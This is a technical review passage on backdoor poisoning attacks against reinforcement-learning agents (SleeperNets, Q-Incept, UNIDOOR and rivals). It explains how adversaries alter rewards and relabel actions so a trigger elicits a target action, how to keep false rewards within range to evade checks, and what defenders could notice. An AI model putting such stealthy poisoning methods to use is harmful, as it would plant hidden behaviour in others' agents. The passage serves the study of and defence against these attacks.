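In Car Racing, SleeperNets needed the full subtraction. Without it, the attack did worse than TrojDRL with the same c = 10, though it left the agent's driving intact. This result is the paper's clearest evidence that dynamic rewards matter.

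In Highway Merge, the subtraction helped with c = 10, but with c = 5 the attack still failed in two of three runs, giving an average of 33.5%. In theory, any positive c should work when α = 1, but a network learning from a few noisy examples evidently needs a wider gap between the actions than the proof requires.

The 100% that SleeperNets reached in Highway Merge apparently came from runs with α = 0 and a c of 30 or 40. Rathbun and colleagues say they didn't test other values of α there because the attack already succeeded with those settings. The largest gap between SleeperNets and its rivals therefore appeared when all three attacks wrote fixed rewards into the triggered steps.

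Rathbun and colleagues credit this gap to the outer-loop approach, which gives the adversary a view of the whole episode. But with α = 0, the adversary picks the steps to alter at random, so it uses that view only to correct the step before each one. The agent's behavior during training may also explain part of the gap. Under TrojDRL, the agent sees the trigger while driving, so as it learns the backdoor, it actually merges to the right, into traffic. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that such collisions made Highway Merge the hardest task for the inner-loop attacks. Under SleeperNets, the agent's ordinary policy chose every recorded merge to the right, probably when merging was safe. If so, the target action loses little later reward in the altered records, and a fixed reward can outweigh the loss.

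None of the experiments separates these explanations. One could separate them by running SleeperNets with α = 0 and without the correction to the earlier step. If it still beat TrojDRL, the timing of the trigger would explain the advantage.

### How large a reward and how much data?

Rathbun and colleagues also varied c and the poisoning rate in Highway Merge, keeping α at 0. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, SleeperNets succeeded 83.6% of the time with c = 10 and 98.9% with c = 20. TrojDRL's success rate rose from 4.3% with c = 10 to 57.2% with c = 40, but raising c to 50 brought no further gain. Its benign return fell from 98.2% to about 91% as c increased. BadRL's success rate never exceeded 0.2%. The paper gives two different figures for TrojDRL with c = 30, 17.3% in one table and 30.6% in another, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

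The next table shows the results at different poisoning rates, with c = 40. The benign return is again in brackets. The paper's own version of the table mistakenly swaps the TrojDRL and BadRL rows, as its text and other tables make clear.

| Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% (99.9%) | 4.7% (98.9%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 0.25% | 95.1% (98.8%) | 5.0% (97.1%) | 0.3% (100%) |
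| 0.5% | 100% (99.1%) | 57.2% (88.7%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 1% | 100% (96.5%) | 73.0% (82.4%) | 0.2% (100%) |
| 2.5% | 100% (98.0%) | 92.1% (89.1%) | 10.9% (99.4%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (77.4%) | 83.9% (64.8%) | 37.4% (93.7%) |

SleeperNets failed almost completely at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but reached 95% success at 0.25%. TrojDRL needed ten times that rate to get above 90%, and the agent then lost about 11% of its return. At 5%, SleeperNets also began to harm ordinary play, although in theory clean states keep their value at any poisoning rate. This is probably because the network has to learn both behaviours with one set of weights from noisy estimates.

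BadRL did poorly in Highway Merge because the task has few states with a high attack value, so the attack used little of its poisoning allowance and rarely showed the agent the trigger.

### A poisoning rate that falls during training

Rathbun and colleagues paused all three attacks whenever the success rate was 100%. This reduced the share of altered steps most for SleeperNets, because it reached 100% early in most tasks. In bitcoin trading, it altered only 0.0006% of the steps, about an eighth of the permitted 0.005%. In Highway Merge, however, it didn't alter a smaller share of steps than the other attacks.

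To alter less data in this way, the adversary has to know how well the backdoor is working. That means testing the partly trained agent on triggered states, which requires more than reading and editing finished episodes. An adversary who controls the training server could probably run this test, but one who can't would have to keep altering data at the full rate.

### Were the comparisons fair?

Rathbun and colleagues did not test either rival attack in its strongest published form. They left out TrojDRL's forced actions, which they think bring no theoretical benefit, and replaced BadRL's tuned trigger with a fixed pattern. Tuning a trigger requires more access, and an adversary could add a tuned trigger to any attack, including SleeperNets. The researchers argue that using the same pattern for every attack lets the comparison show which way of setting rewards works better.

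The choice is reasonable for that purpose. The shared trigger on image-based tasks was also larger than the one in TrojDRL's Atari experiments. It covered 6 by 6 pixels on all four images, rather than 3 by 3 on only the newest one, which should have made the rival attacks somewhat easier. But in Highway Merge, the target action is the opposite of what the agent should do, so forced actions would probably help TrojDRL most there. The 57.2% is TrojDRL's result with access only to states and rewards, and the full attack might do considerably better.

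The retest of BadRL on Breakout agrees fairly well with the 93% that Cui and colleagues reported at the same poisoning rate without their tuned trigger. Rathbun and colleagues measured 99.3% with c = 5 but only 40.8% with c = 1, so a fixed reward had to be large enough even in an easy game.

The experiments also cover fewer settings than the attack is meant to handle. The algorithm should work with learners that keep old transitions, such as DQN, but all the tests used PPO. All six tasks had a few discrete actions, in some cases because Rathbun and colleagues divided a continuous range. They left agents that learn from recorded datasets to future work.

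### Rewards without a limit

The main weakness that Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge is the size of the altered rewards. The adversary has to subtract the value of the next state, and the method doesn't limit that amount. In the survival task, with a true reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, surviving is worth 100. If the agent takes the target action on a triggered step, the adversary therefore records a reward of about −98. The previous step's reward has to rise to about 99. Every other reward in the record is 1.

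A user who looks for outliers would find that pair immediately. Rathbun and colleagues expect such scans to become more sensitive and attacks to adapt. The adversary can lower α to make the rewards less conspicuous, but the attack then stopped working in Car Racing. Some training code also clips rewards to a fixed range before the agent learns from them, which would remove most of the correction.

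## What if rewards must stay within their normal range?

Q-Incept keeps every altered reward between the smallest and largest true rewards, which avoids the outliers that could expose SleeperNets. It makes up for the weaker rewards by also changing some of the recorded actions. *Adversarial Inception for Bounded Backdoor Poisoning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) first described the attack, and Rathbun and colleagues published the conference version under a new title in 2025.

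### Where the limits come from

Every task has a smallest possible reward, r_min, and a largest one, r_max. If an agent earns 1 for breaking a brick and nothing otherwise, r_min is 0 and r_max is 1. A user who knows both limits can run a range check, which flags any recorded reward outside them. In Rathbun and colleagues' version, the user stops training at the first flag and looks for the intruder.

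The check needs no clean data for comparison, but the user has to know the limits before training starts. That is easy for a game, but in the bitcoin task a day's profit has no obvious maximum, so the user would have to set wide limits, which would let the adversary make larger changes to the rewards.

Training code often imposes its own limits on rewards. Code for Atari games commonly reduces each reward to its sign (+1, 0 or −1), so that the same settings suit games with very different scores. Rathbun and colleagues' code probably did this too, because they give the natural range of rewards in Q*bert as 0 to 1 even though their agents scored around 18,000 points. Other code normalises rewards, dividing them by a running measure of their spread. This does not cut off large values, but a few huge false rewards would inflate the measure and shrink all the true ones, which could slow the agent's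 learning of its real task.

When the trigger is present, TrojDRL records a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for any other action. In a game whose true rewards run from 0 to 1, the −1 would fail a check that rewards are within their normal range. To pass, the adversary has to record 0 instead, which halves the difference in reward between the target action and the others.

Clipping does more damage to SleeperNets. Suppose true rewards run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 10. With full subtraction and c = 1, SleeperNets records 1 − 9 = −8 for the target action and −1 − 9 = −10 for any other. Clipping to the permitted range turns both into 0, so the altered reward no longer favours the target action.

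### Forced and relabelled actions

Rathbun and colleagues show what the limits do to an attack with a small task, similar to the survival task that defeated fixed rewards. The agent makes one choice. The ordinary action leads to a state called "Prosper", where the agent earns 1 at every later step. The target action ends the game with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary action is worth

0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9

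The adversary adds the trigger and records the largest permitted reward, 1, for the target action and the smallest, 0, for the ordinary one. The target action is then worth 1 and the ordinary action is still worth 9. If L is the later reward that the agent loses by taking the target action, an attack that changes only rewards needs

r_max − r_min > L

Here that would mean 1 > 9, which is false. The attack could succeed only with γ below 1/2, when the agent discounts the future so heavily that prospering is worth less than 1.

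TrojDRL's strong adversary can also force the target action. This makes the agent try the action more often, but the action still ends the game with a return of 1. Suppose the adversary forces the target action on half of the triggered steps and the agent takes the ordinary action on the rest. The critic learns that V = 5, so the target action has an advantage of −4 and the ordinary action has an advantage of +4. Each forced trial therefore trains the agent to avoid the target action, and forcing helps only where the rewards already favour that action.

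Q-Incept relabels the action instead. The agent takes the ordinary action and reaches "Prosper". The adversary then rewrites the record to show that the trigger was present, the agent took the target action and the reward was 1. In the record, the target action now leads to "Prosper" and is worth 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for the ordinary action, so the agent learns to prefer it. After deployment, the target action has its real consequence, and the game ends when the agent takes it.

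The same thing happens in the running Breakout example, where the ball is falling to the left of the paddle. Suppose saving the ball is worth 2.5 because a miss would also end the game. With rewards limited to 0 and 1, an attack that changes only rewards makes moving right worth 1 and moving left worth 2.5. If the adversary instead takes a step in which the paddle moved left and saved the ball, and changes the recorded action to "right" and the reward to 1, moving right appears to be worth 3.5.

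An earlier theoretical result also supports combining the two kinds of tampering. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied an adversary who sits between the agent and its environment and tries to teach it a bad policy in every state, without a trigger. They proved that when rewards must stay between 0 and 1, changing only the rewards fails in some tasks and changing only the actions fails in others. An adversary who changes both can always succeed against an agent that learns efficiently. The impossibility proofs assume that the adversary interferes only when the agent departs from the target policy, so they don't rule out attacks that also raise the target action's own reward.

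Rangi and colleagues' attack is nearly the reverse of Q-Incept, which gives the target action the consequences of a good action. Their adversary instead gives every other action the consequences of the target action. Whenever the agent chooses another action, the adversary carries out the target action in its place and reports a reward of 0. The agent then learns as if its own choice had led to the same next state as the target action would have, but for less reward. In both attacks, the action recorded for the agent differs from the one carried out. This is not true of TrojDRL's forced actions, which are recorded as taken.

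In the attack by Rangi and colleagues, the adversary also intervenes less often as training goes on, because the agent learns to follow the target policy and needs less correction. The total number of interventions grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes require only about ten times as many interventions.

### The altered task in theory

Rathbun and colleagues call their general method adversarial inception. As with SleeperNets, they define an altered task in which the best possible behaviour is the one the adversary wants. They also keep the two SleeperNets assumptions about the trigger.

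The first change is to the transitions. If the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, the environment instead carries out the action with the highest value in the clean version of that state. Other actions work as usual. The target action therefore always leads to the best available outcome during training.

The second change is to the reward. The adversary adds a bonus when the agent takes the target action and, as in SleeperNets, corrects the previous reward, here by lowering it by γ times the bonus. Since the previous reward can't fall below r_min either, the bonus can be no larger than

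(previous reward − r_min) / γ

and it must not lift the current reward above r_max. A penalty for other actions follows the same logic in reverse, with the previous reward rising.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.9, the previous reward was 0.45 and the triggered step's reward is 0.2. The largest bonus the adversary can add is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5, so it records 0.7 for the triggered step and reduces the previous reward to 0. The two steps contribute 0.63 to the return both before the change (0.45 + 0.9 × 0.2) and after it (0 + 0.9 × 0.7).

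This has two effects, both proved as theorems. First, the target action is the best action in every triggered state, whatever policy the agent follows elsewhere. Second, a policy is optimal in the clean states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the true task. A perfect learner would therefore take the target action whenever it saw the trigger and otherwise do the true task as well as possible, while every reward stayed in range.

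The first theorem is slightly weaker than it sounds. If the previous reward is r_min, the adversary cannot add a bonus, and if the current reward is r_min, it cannot add a penalty. In Breakout, both rewards are 0 on most steps. When the adversary can add neither, the target action has exactly the same value as the best ordinary action, and a perfect learner could choose either. The proof leaves out the limits on the reward, which hides these ties, but it still shows only that the target action is at least as good as the others.

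The proof of the second theorem is also flawed. In one direction, it reverses the inequality in the lemma it depends on. The part the adversary needs still holds, by a simpler argument. Every step in the altered task follows the true rules under some action, and the corrections cancel the false rewards, so no policy can earn more from a clean state than the best policy earns in the true task. An agent that plays perfectly and takes the target action in triggered states earns exactly that much. The converse needs an extra condition, because an agent that plays perfectly until the trigger appears and then takes a different, harmful action isn't optimal in the altered task.

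Daze, the attack through an untrusted simulator, later put a similar substitution into practice while the agent was playing. It gives the target action the value of the agent's own ordinary play rather than the value of the best action. Rathbun and colleagues point out that an adversary must read the rewards to learn which actions led to high returns.

### From the theory to Q-Incept

The adversary behind Q-Incept works on finished stretches of play and can't change what the environment does. It can only change the record:

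1. The agent plays without a trigger. The adversary notes the smallest and largest rewards it has seen so far and uses them as its limits.
2. It scores each step, using its own estimate of the action values, to see how well or badly that step went.
3. It draws a share β of the steps at random, favouring those with very high or very low scores.
4. It adds the trigger to each chosen state. If the step went well, it rewrites the action as the target action. If the step went badly, it leaves the action alone.
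5. It records the largest reward for the target action and the smallest for any other, and then corrects the previous reward as far as the limits allow.
6. The victim learns from the altered record, and the adversary updates its own estimates from the agent's ordinary play.

The agent learns from the good steps that the target action leads to good results when the trigger is present, and from the bad steps that other actions don't. In the Breakout example, if the agent saves the ball by moving left, the altered record shows that moving right saved it. If the agent stands still and misses, the record shows it standing still with the trigger present and losing. The printed algorithm doesn't exclude bad steps on which the agent took the target action. Those steps would get the largest reward but keep their bad consequences, and would work against the backdoor.

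The theory substitutes the best action, but in this procedure the adversary can only relabel good actions that the agent took. To find them, the adversary trains a separate deep Q-network alongside the agent. This network's estimates are close to random early in training, so the adversary waits for between 4% and 10% of the training steps, depending on the task, before it alters anything.

The score is the estimated value of the action taken minus an average value under the agent's policy. In the printed formula, this average seems to cover the states and actions the agent encounters in general, not just the other actions in the same state. A mediocre move in a strong position could therefore score higher than an excellent move in a weak one.

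The preference for extreme steps also depends on the size of the task's rewards. Suppose three steps score 0.21, −0.6 and 0.05. The adversary weights each by e raised to the absolute score, so it picks them with probabilities of 30%, 44% and 26%, not far from a uniform random choice. If every reward in the task were ten times as large, the probabilities would be 2%, 98% and less than 1%.

Q-Incept uses stronger rewards than the theory allows, recording the largest reward for every target action even when the previous reward leaves no room to compensate. For example, if both rewards were 0, the adversary records 1 for the target action and would have to lower the previous reward to −0.9 to compensate. The limit keeps the previous reward at 0, so the earlier step looks better than it is. The attack therefore avoids the ties described above but no longer keeps clean states at exactly their true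 value. Rathbun and colleagues found that these rewards produced higher attack success than the theoretical ones, with similar returns on the intended task.

*ORAN-DEFEND* uses the name Q-Incept for a somewhat different attack, which inserts invented transitions into the replay memory. The original Q-Incept edits transitions that the agent really produced, so the next state in each record is always one that occurred in the task.

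### Results on seven tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL on seven tasks, restricting all three to rewards within the range observed so far. Four tasks were the Atari games Q*bert, Frogger, Pacman and Breakout. Two more, Highway Merge and Safety Car, came from the SleeperNets experiments. In the seventh, CAGE Challenge 2 (CAGE-2), the agent defends a simulated computer network, and the target action is to do nothing. The researchers trained the agents with PPO, using five random seeds per setting, and averaged each result over 100 episodes.

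They tested two poisoning rates on each task. The higher rate was 0.3% on the Atari games, 1% on CAGE-2 and 10% on Highway Merge. The table gives attack success rates.

| Task | Q-Incept, higher rate | Q-Incept, lower rate | SleeperNets, lower rate | TrojDRL, lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 100% | 100% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| Frogger | 100% | 89.5% | 45.9% | 44.0% |
| Pacman | 100% | 60.1% | 42.7% | 48.9% |
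| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 100% | 84.0% | 53.4% |
| CAGE-2 | 93.2% | 30.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway Merge | 61.6% | 53.0% | 1.5% | 3.3% |

On CAGE-2 and Highway Merge, neither rival attack succeeded more than 6% of the time, even at the higher poisoning rate. With unlimited rewards, SleeperNets had succeeded every time on Highway Merge at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Poisoning more data did not reliably help the rival attacks, and on Frogger and Pacman their success sometimes fell as the poisoning rate rose.

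Limiting rewards can have little effect on the success of an attack that relabels actions. In Q*bert, Q-Incept still succeeded 98.3% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.03%, close to SleeperNets' result in that game with unlimited rewards. At 0.01%, Q-Incept's success rate dropped to 21.1%.

Breakout was the exception, since all three attacks worked there. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that single actions matter little in Breakout because the player can often stand still for several steps without consequence. L in the condition above is therefore small, and a gap of 1 is enough. The result is a little surprising because Kiourti and colleagues had failed on Breakout with nearly the same pair of rewards, when they rewarded the target action without penalising the others. The later tests used a larger trigger and a different learning algorithm, either of which could explain the difference.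 In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can lose the game at once, so the target action does more harm and is harder to teach.

Some of the averages come from very uneven runs. On Pacman at the lower rate, Q-Incept's 60.1% average has a standard deviation of 46.1 percentage points, so the attack probably worked almost fully with some seeds and hardly at all with others. The rival attacks varied by 30 to 41 points, so the table doesn't establish which attack is best for Pacman at this rate.

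The backdoored agents mostly did their intended tasks about equally well under all three attacks. Q-Incept again compared least favourably on Pacman at the lower poisoning rate, where its agents scored 457 on average, compared with 585 for SleeperNets. On CAGE-2, where the agent loses points when it fails to defend the network, Q-Incept's average returns stayed between about −44 and −51 across four poisoning rates, while TrojDRL's ranged from −39 to −64.

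The poisoning rate on Highway Merge was high, at 10%, but the agent trained for only 100,000 steps, so the adversary could alter at most 10,000 of them. In Q*bert, a rate of 0.3% over 15 million steps allowed up to 45,000 alterations. When an agent learns quickly, the adversary has fewer steps to alter and must alter a larger share of them. The high rate is still a drawback for the adversary, because anyone who inspected the record would not have to look at many transitions before finding an altered one.

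### Did the rivals get a fair test?

For TrojDRL, Rathbun and colleagues set c to 100 and clipped it to the permitted range, so the attack always recorded the largest or smallest permitted reward. An attack with fixed rewards can hardly do better within that range.

SleeperNets is a harder case. They ran it with α = 1, which subtracts the whole value of the next state, arguing that this makes full use of the permitted range. But the subtraction can push both rewards to the same limit, as in the example with a next state worth 10. In a task with mostly negative returns, such as CAGE-2, it would push both to the upper limit. A version with α = 0 and a large c would have recorded r_max for the target action and r_min for the others, and would probably have been a stronger baseline. In the SleeperNets paper, that version did best on Highway Merge, although with unlimited rewards.

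This weakness can't explain every result, since the clipped SleeperNets succeeded every time on Breakout. Some of its altered rewards must still have differed after clipping, perhaps on steps with little later reward left to subtract. But the low percentages are weaker evidence than they seem about what an outer-loop attack without relabelling could achieve.

Rathbun and colleagues left BadRL out of the comparison, partly because it had often done worse than TrojDRL without its tuned trigger.

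The triggers were also easy to learn in two of the tasks, Safety Car and CAGE-2. The researchers added a yes-or-no value to the agent's observation and set it to 1 to show the trigger. This design guarantees that no natural state contains the trigger, and the comparison is fair because all the attacks benefited equally. But a real agent would rarely have a spare input of this kind, so the success rates on these tasks may be higher than they would be with a less convenient trigger.

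### How much does relabelling contribute?

To isolate the effect of relabelling, Rathbun and colleagues ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without it. The adversary still picked the extreme steps, added the trigger and recorded the same kind of bounded rewards. At a poisoning rate of 1%, attack success stayed below 5%, compared with 93.2% for the full attack. They conclude that relabelling matters more than the choice of steps or rewards.

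The result is clear, but relabelling does two things. It gives the target action good consequences, which is the effect the theory describes. It also creates examples of the target action, whereas SleeperNets relies on those that occur in the agent's ordinary play. The target action in CAGE-2 is to do nothing, which a trained agent will seldom choose because it has many other actions available and doing nothing is never a good idea. The attack without relabelling may have failed partly because its records hardly ever contained the target action. Relabelling steps at random, regardless of how good they were, would supply the examples without favouring good consequences. Comparing that attack with Q-Incept would separate the two effects.

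Q-Incept's success also depends on how accurately the adversary estimates the value of actions. On Highway Merge, Rathbun and colleagues replaced the Q-network that learns during the attack with one they had fully trained beforehand, and success rose from 61.6% to 93.4% at the same 10% rate. The weaker result comes largely from the short training run, which ends before the adversary has learned which actions are good. But training the network beforehand requires the adversary to have its own copy of the task, and Q-Incept was meant to work without one.

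The attack also worked in a preliminary test on agents that learn with DQN, though somewhat less well. On Q*bert it succeeded 92.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and 88.5% at 1%, and the agents scored about as well as unpoisoned ones. DQN keeps old transitions for a long time, and a step that looked good early in training may look poor later, so the researchers altered each transition after the agent had drawn it from memory. An adversary would have to intervene inside the learning process in this way, or track and update every transition it had changed.

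### What a user could still notice

According to Rathbun and colleagues, the rewards that Q-Incept records in Q*bert can't be told apart from natural ones. A check on their range would indeed miss them, and there are also few false rewards to find. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, with half of the altered steps relabelled, the adversary adds at most about 1.5 false rewards per 1,000 steps, each worth 1. A good Breakout player who breaks a brick every 20 steps earns 50 real rewards in the same number of steps.

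A stricter check might still detect the tampering. Where every true reward is exactly 0 or 1, the correction to the previous step can leave a value in between. If the previous reward was 1 and the adversary raises the current one from 0 to 1, then with γ = 0.99 the previous reward becomes 0.01, which is within the range but could not have come from any event in the game. A user who recomputed rewards from the recorded screens would also find rewards for bricks that never broke.

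The relabelled actions are the more distinctive trace. On most tasks the adversary changed the action on about half of the steps it poisoned. On CAGE-2 the share rose to around 87% by the end of training, probably because the agent was by then taking good actions most of the time. Rathbun and colleagues consider relabelling much stealthier than forcing actions, since nothing unusual happens in the environment while the agent trains. To detect the relabelling, the user would have to know what each action should lead to. That isn't difficult in Breakout, where a record of "right" followed by a paddle further to the left is plainly wrong. It would be harder on a computer network, where the effects of an action may be delayed or invisible. A separate log of the actions sent to the environment would expose the changes in any task, as long as the adversary couldn't edit that log too.

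Q-Incept also slows training. On the researchers' desktop machine, the Q*bert agent trained at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with 987 under TrojDRL and 1,038 under SleeperNets. They think training the two networks in parallel would reduce the delay.

Rathbun and colleagues assume that an intruder could get into the training machine. To support this, they cite a Verizon report of at least 5,175 system intrusions in 2024. That figure covers intrusions of every kind.

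Later attacks follow different constraints. SpecDRL, described in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, bounds how far its false rewards can shift the agent's overall returns, which a user may well be monitoring during training. Daze and the attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* don't falsify rewards at all, so checking that rewards are within their normal range would not detect them. Such a check would also miss the trigger itself, which other defences target by cleaning the agent's observations.

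### Can the design of a task blunt the attack?

Rathbun and colleagues give three reasons why Highway Merge resisted all the attacks. Its rewards are always positive, so the adversary can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger. Agents learn the task very quickly. And a crash ends the episode, so an agent that merges into traffic loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. The researchers suggest that people who design training tasks might use such features deliberately to weaken backdoor attacks.

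For attacks that change only rewards, the condition r_max − r_min > L supports this idea. If the reward on each step is small and the harm from bad actions comes through their later consequences, the adversary can add little reward to make those actions attractive. Nobody has yet tested this idea by comparing two versions of the same task, and the seven tasks differ in too many ways to show which feature caused the different results. Ending episodes early could also make some tasks harder to learn.

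The protection looks weaker against relabelling. The adversary gives the target action the consequences of a good action, so a large L is no longer an obstacle. An adversary with a fully trained Q-network reached 93.4% on Highway Merge, with the task's rewards, quick learning and sudden endings all unchanged. Those features seem to have protected the agent mainly by leaving the adversary too little time to learn the task's values, and an adversary who already knew the values overcame most of that protection.

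## How can the backdoor reward be set for an unfamiliar task or for continuous actions?

An adversary who can write any reward into the record must still choose its size, and a value that works in one task can fail in another. In *UNIDOOR*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried TrojDRL's rewards of +1 and −1 on a range of simulated tasks. Agents controlling Hopper, the one-legged robot, took the target action 99.5% of the time when they saw the trigger. But their benign return was only 44%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the task's target score. In Predator-prey, a game of pursuit between several agents, the same rewards left ordinary play intact, but the attack succeeded as little as 2.8% of the time.

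The researchers also varied TrojDRL's fixed reward across 38 backdoor designs on six tasks, and no value worked for all of them. An adversary could train many agents with different rewards and keep the best value, but may get only one run when tampering with someone else's training.

Continuous actions, such as motor torques, are also difficult because the agent almost never takes the exact target action by chance, which leaves the adversary with almost nothing to reward.

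### How often would the agent hit the target by chance?

Suppose a robot has one joint, the agent can set its torque anywhere from −1 to 1, and the adversary's target is a torque of 1. An agent that picks torques uniformly at random has zero probability of choosing exactly 1. If the adversary accepts anything from 0.95 upwards, the agent hits the target on 0.05 / 2 = 2.5% of steps. If three joints must all have torques in that range, the chance is 0.025³, or 1 in 64,000, and with six joints it is about 1 in 4 billion.

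TrojDRL altered 20,000 steps in each Atari game. In that many steps on the three-jointed robot, the target action would appear 0.3 times on average, so the adversary would probably record a reward of −1 at every altered step. The critic would learn that triggered states are worth −1 whatever the agent does, and the rewards would not favor any torque over another.

### A reward that changes during training

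UNIDOOR treats the intended task and the backdoor as two tasks that one network has to learn. The adversary tracks both and adjusts c, the size of the false reward, while the agent trains.

For the intended task, the adversary adds up the rewards in each finished episode and converts the total to the 0-to-1 scale. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the published target is 475 points and the minimum is 0, so 380 points count as 0.8. For the backdoor, the adversary occasionally shows the agent the trigger and notes whether it responds with the target action. Single results are noisy, so both figures are running averages that give the latest result a weight of 1% and the previous average 99%. The averages start at 0 and lag behind the agent's performance, reaching only 0.63 after 100 perfect results in a row.

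The adversary doesn't alter any data until the buffer holds ten episodes or, in tasks where the agent makes little progress at first, until the benign return reaches 5%. Ma and colleagues reason that the backdoor is easier to learn than the intended task and could otherwise dominate early training. While waiting, the adversary records the smallest and largest true rewards and uses their midpoint as the first value of c. The published rule covers only positive rewards, so it's unclear how to start in a task like Pendulum, where the agent's scores are negative.

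After the pause, the adversary alters one transition at a time, at random or at regular intervals. It adds the trigger to the state, and on a fixed share of these transitions it also replaces the action with the target action. For continuous actions, it adds random noise of up to 0.025 in either direction. It then records a reward of +c if the action is close enough to the target and −c if it isn't. The other altered transitions keep the agent's own action, because the agent also needs examples of what to avoid.

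Unlike Q-Incept, UNIDOOR doesn't select good actions to relabel. But an agent that has learned its task mostly acts well, so the later rewards on these transitions should seldom count against the target action.

The adversary adjusts c by comparing its two running averages with a schedule. The expected benign return rises linearly from 0 at the end of the pause to 97% three-quarters of the way through training. The expected attack success rate reaches 97% by the halfway point. The adversary at first only raises c, then narrows down its value once the attack success rate has settled.

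| Phase | What the adversary observes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Raising c | Benign return is on schedule, but attack success is behind | Adds a fixed amount to c |
| Raising c | Attack success is catching up with benign return | Adds a fixed amount to c |
| Narrowing | Benign return is behind schedule and not improving | Makes c the new upper limit and moves it halfway to the lower limit |
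| Narrowing | Attack success is behind schedule and not improving | Makes c the new lower limit and moves it halfway to the upper limit |

Suppose c is 5 and its limits are 1 and 9. If benign return falls behind, 5 becomes the upper limit and c drops to 3. If the attack then weakens, 3 becomes the lower limit and c rises to 4. The limits only move inwards, which stops c from swinging back and forth but also makes mistakes permanent. If benign return had dipped for some unrelated reason, the adversary could never raise c above 5.

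The method also assumes that a larger c strengthens the backdoor and harms ordinary performance, as Ma and colleagues saw in their first experiments. The first phase does not cap c, so if the attack stays behind schedule, c can grow until a range check would flag it.

### What counts as success with continuous actions?

With continuous actions, the adversary tries to minimize the distance between the agent's action and the target action, and researchers count an action as a success if that distance is within a tolerance. Ma and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, which combines the errors on all joints, with a tolerance of 0.05. In their work on Daze, Rathbun and colleagues use only the largest error on any joint, with a tolerance of 0.2. *Fox in the Henhouse* also uses the largest error, but over a sequence of four actions and with a tolerance of 0.01.

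These choices can change the measured success rate of an attack from 100% to 0%. Suppose a robot has six joints and the agent always misses the target torque by 0.04 on each. The largest error is 0.04, so the success rate is 100% under the Daze rule. The Euclidean distance is 0.04 × √6 ≈ 0.098, so the success rate is 0% under the UNIDOOR rule. The robot would probably fall over either way, so a low success rate with a tight tolerance doesn't mean that the trigger is harmless. With a loose tolerance, an adversary can also get a high success rate without precise control of the agent's actions.

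The success rate expected by chance also differs between tasks. A success rate of 50% is no evidence of a backdoor in CartPole, which has two actions, but it would be strong evidence on a robot with several joints.

UNIDOOR uses the same tolerance to decide which actions to reward, so loosening it doesn't simply make the attack look better. When Ma and colleagues widened it slightly, performance didn't steadily improve. They suggest a wider tolerance blurs the link between the trigger and the target action.

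*TrojanTO* (2025) reports that success rates vary greatly with the target action, so it tests several kinds of target, including fixed random ones. On the robots, the UNIDOOR targets were torques of 1 or −1 on every joint. An extreme torque may be one of the easier targets, because an agent can reach it by pushing as hard as it can.

### Rewarding near misses

An adversary can also deal with rare target actions by grading the false rewards. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions, they made the false reward depend on the action's distance from the target, so that closer actions earned higher rewards. Daze works similarly. The further the agent's action is from the target, the longer the simulator carries out random actions.

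Grading worked for Daze but not for the attacks that alter rewards, which had low success rates on the three MuJoCo robots. The adapted TrojDRL also damaged ordinary performance. Its benign return on Half Cheetah was 604, compared with 1,736 for an unpoisoned agent. On the camera-guided robot at the intersection, the adapted SleeperNets succeeded 99.8% of the time in simulation, but its average benign return fell from 238 to 159 and varied widely between runs.

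Rathbun and colleagues left out Q-Incept because it picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is easy with a short list of actions but not with a continuous range. They didn't test UNIDOOR, so their results don't show whether relabelling works better than grading. In the UNIDOOR experiments, TrojDRL's plain +1 and −1 rewards succeeded at least 95% of the time on three similar robots, with a much tighter tolerance. Ma and colleagues had apparently given TrojDRL relabelled actions as well, since UNIDOOR did far worse on those robots without them.

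### Results on 11 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested 53 backdoor designs on 11 tasks. Six of the tasks were standard control tasks from OpenAI's Gym collection, three were robot tasks from PyBullet, and two were multi-agent games, Predator-prey and WorldCom. They used PPO for the first nine. For the games they used DDPG, which learns one action for each state instead of action probabilities, and MADDPG, a version that trains several agents together. They ran each of the 13 combinations of task and algorithm with three random seeds.

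To compare ways of setting the reward, they took only the reward rule from each rival attack. TrojDRL sets the reward to +1 or −1. BadRL uses the smallest positive reward in the task. IDT, an attack built around triggers that resemble normal states, turns a negative reward positive when the agent takes the target action. TW, originally a watermark for proving who owns an agent, adds 10 to the reward for the target action. The table's combined score is the harmonic mean of attack success and benign return, averaged over the 13 combinations.

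| Reward rule | Success, one backdoor | Benign return | Combined score | Success, several backdoors | Benign return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIDOOR | 85.0% | 93.9% | 86.1% | 67.7% | 95.6% | 73.0% |
| TW | 73.6% | 75.4% | 58.4% | 66.2% | 83.1% | 58.0% |
| TrojDRL | 57.6% | 90.8% | 55.5% | 53.1% | 94.3% | 55.7% |
| IDT | 29.8% | 97.1% | 35.9% | 24.5% | 98.9% | 31.8% |
| BadRL | 29.8% | 98.4% | 34.9% | 27.4% | 99.2% | 33.4% |

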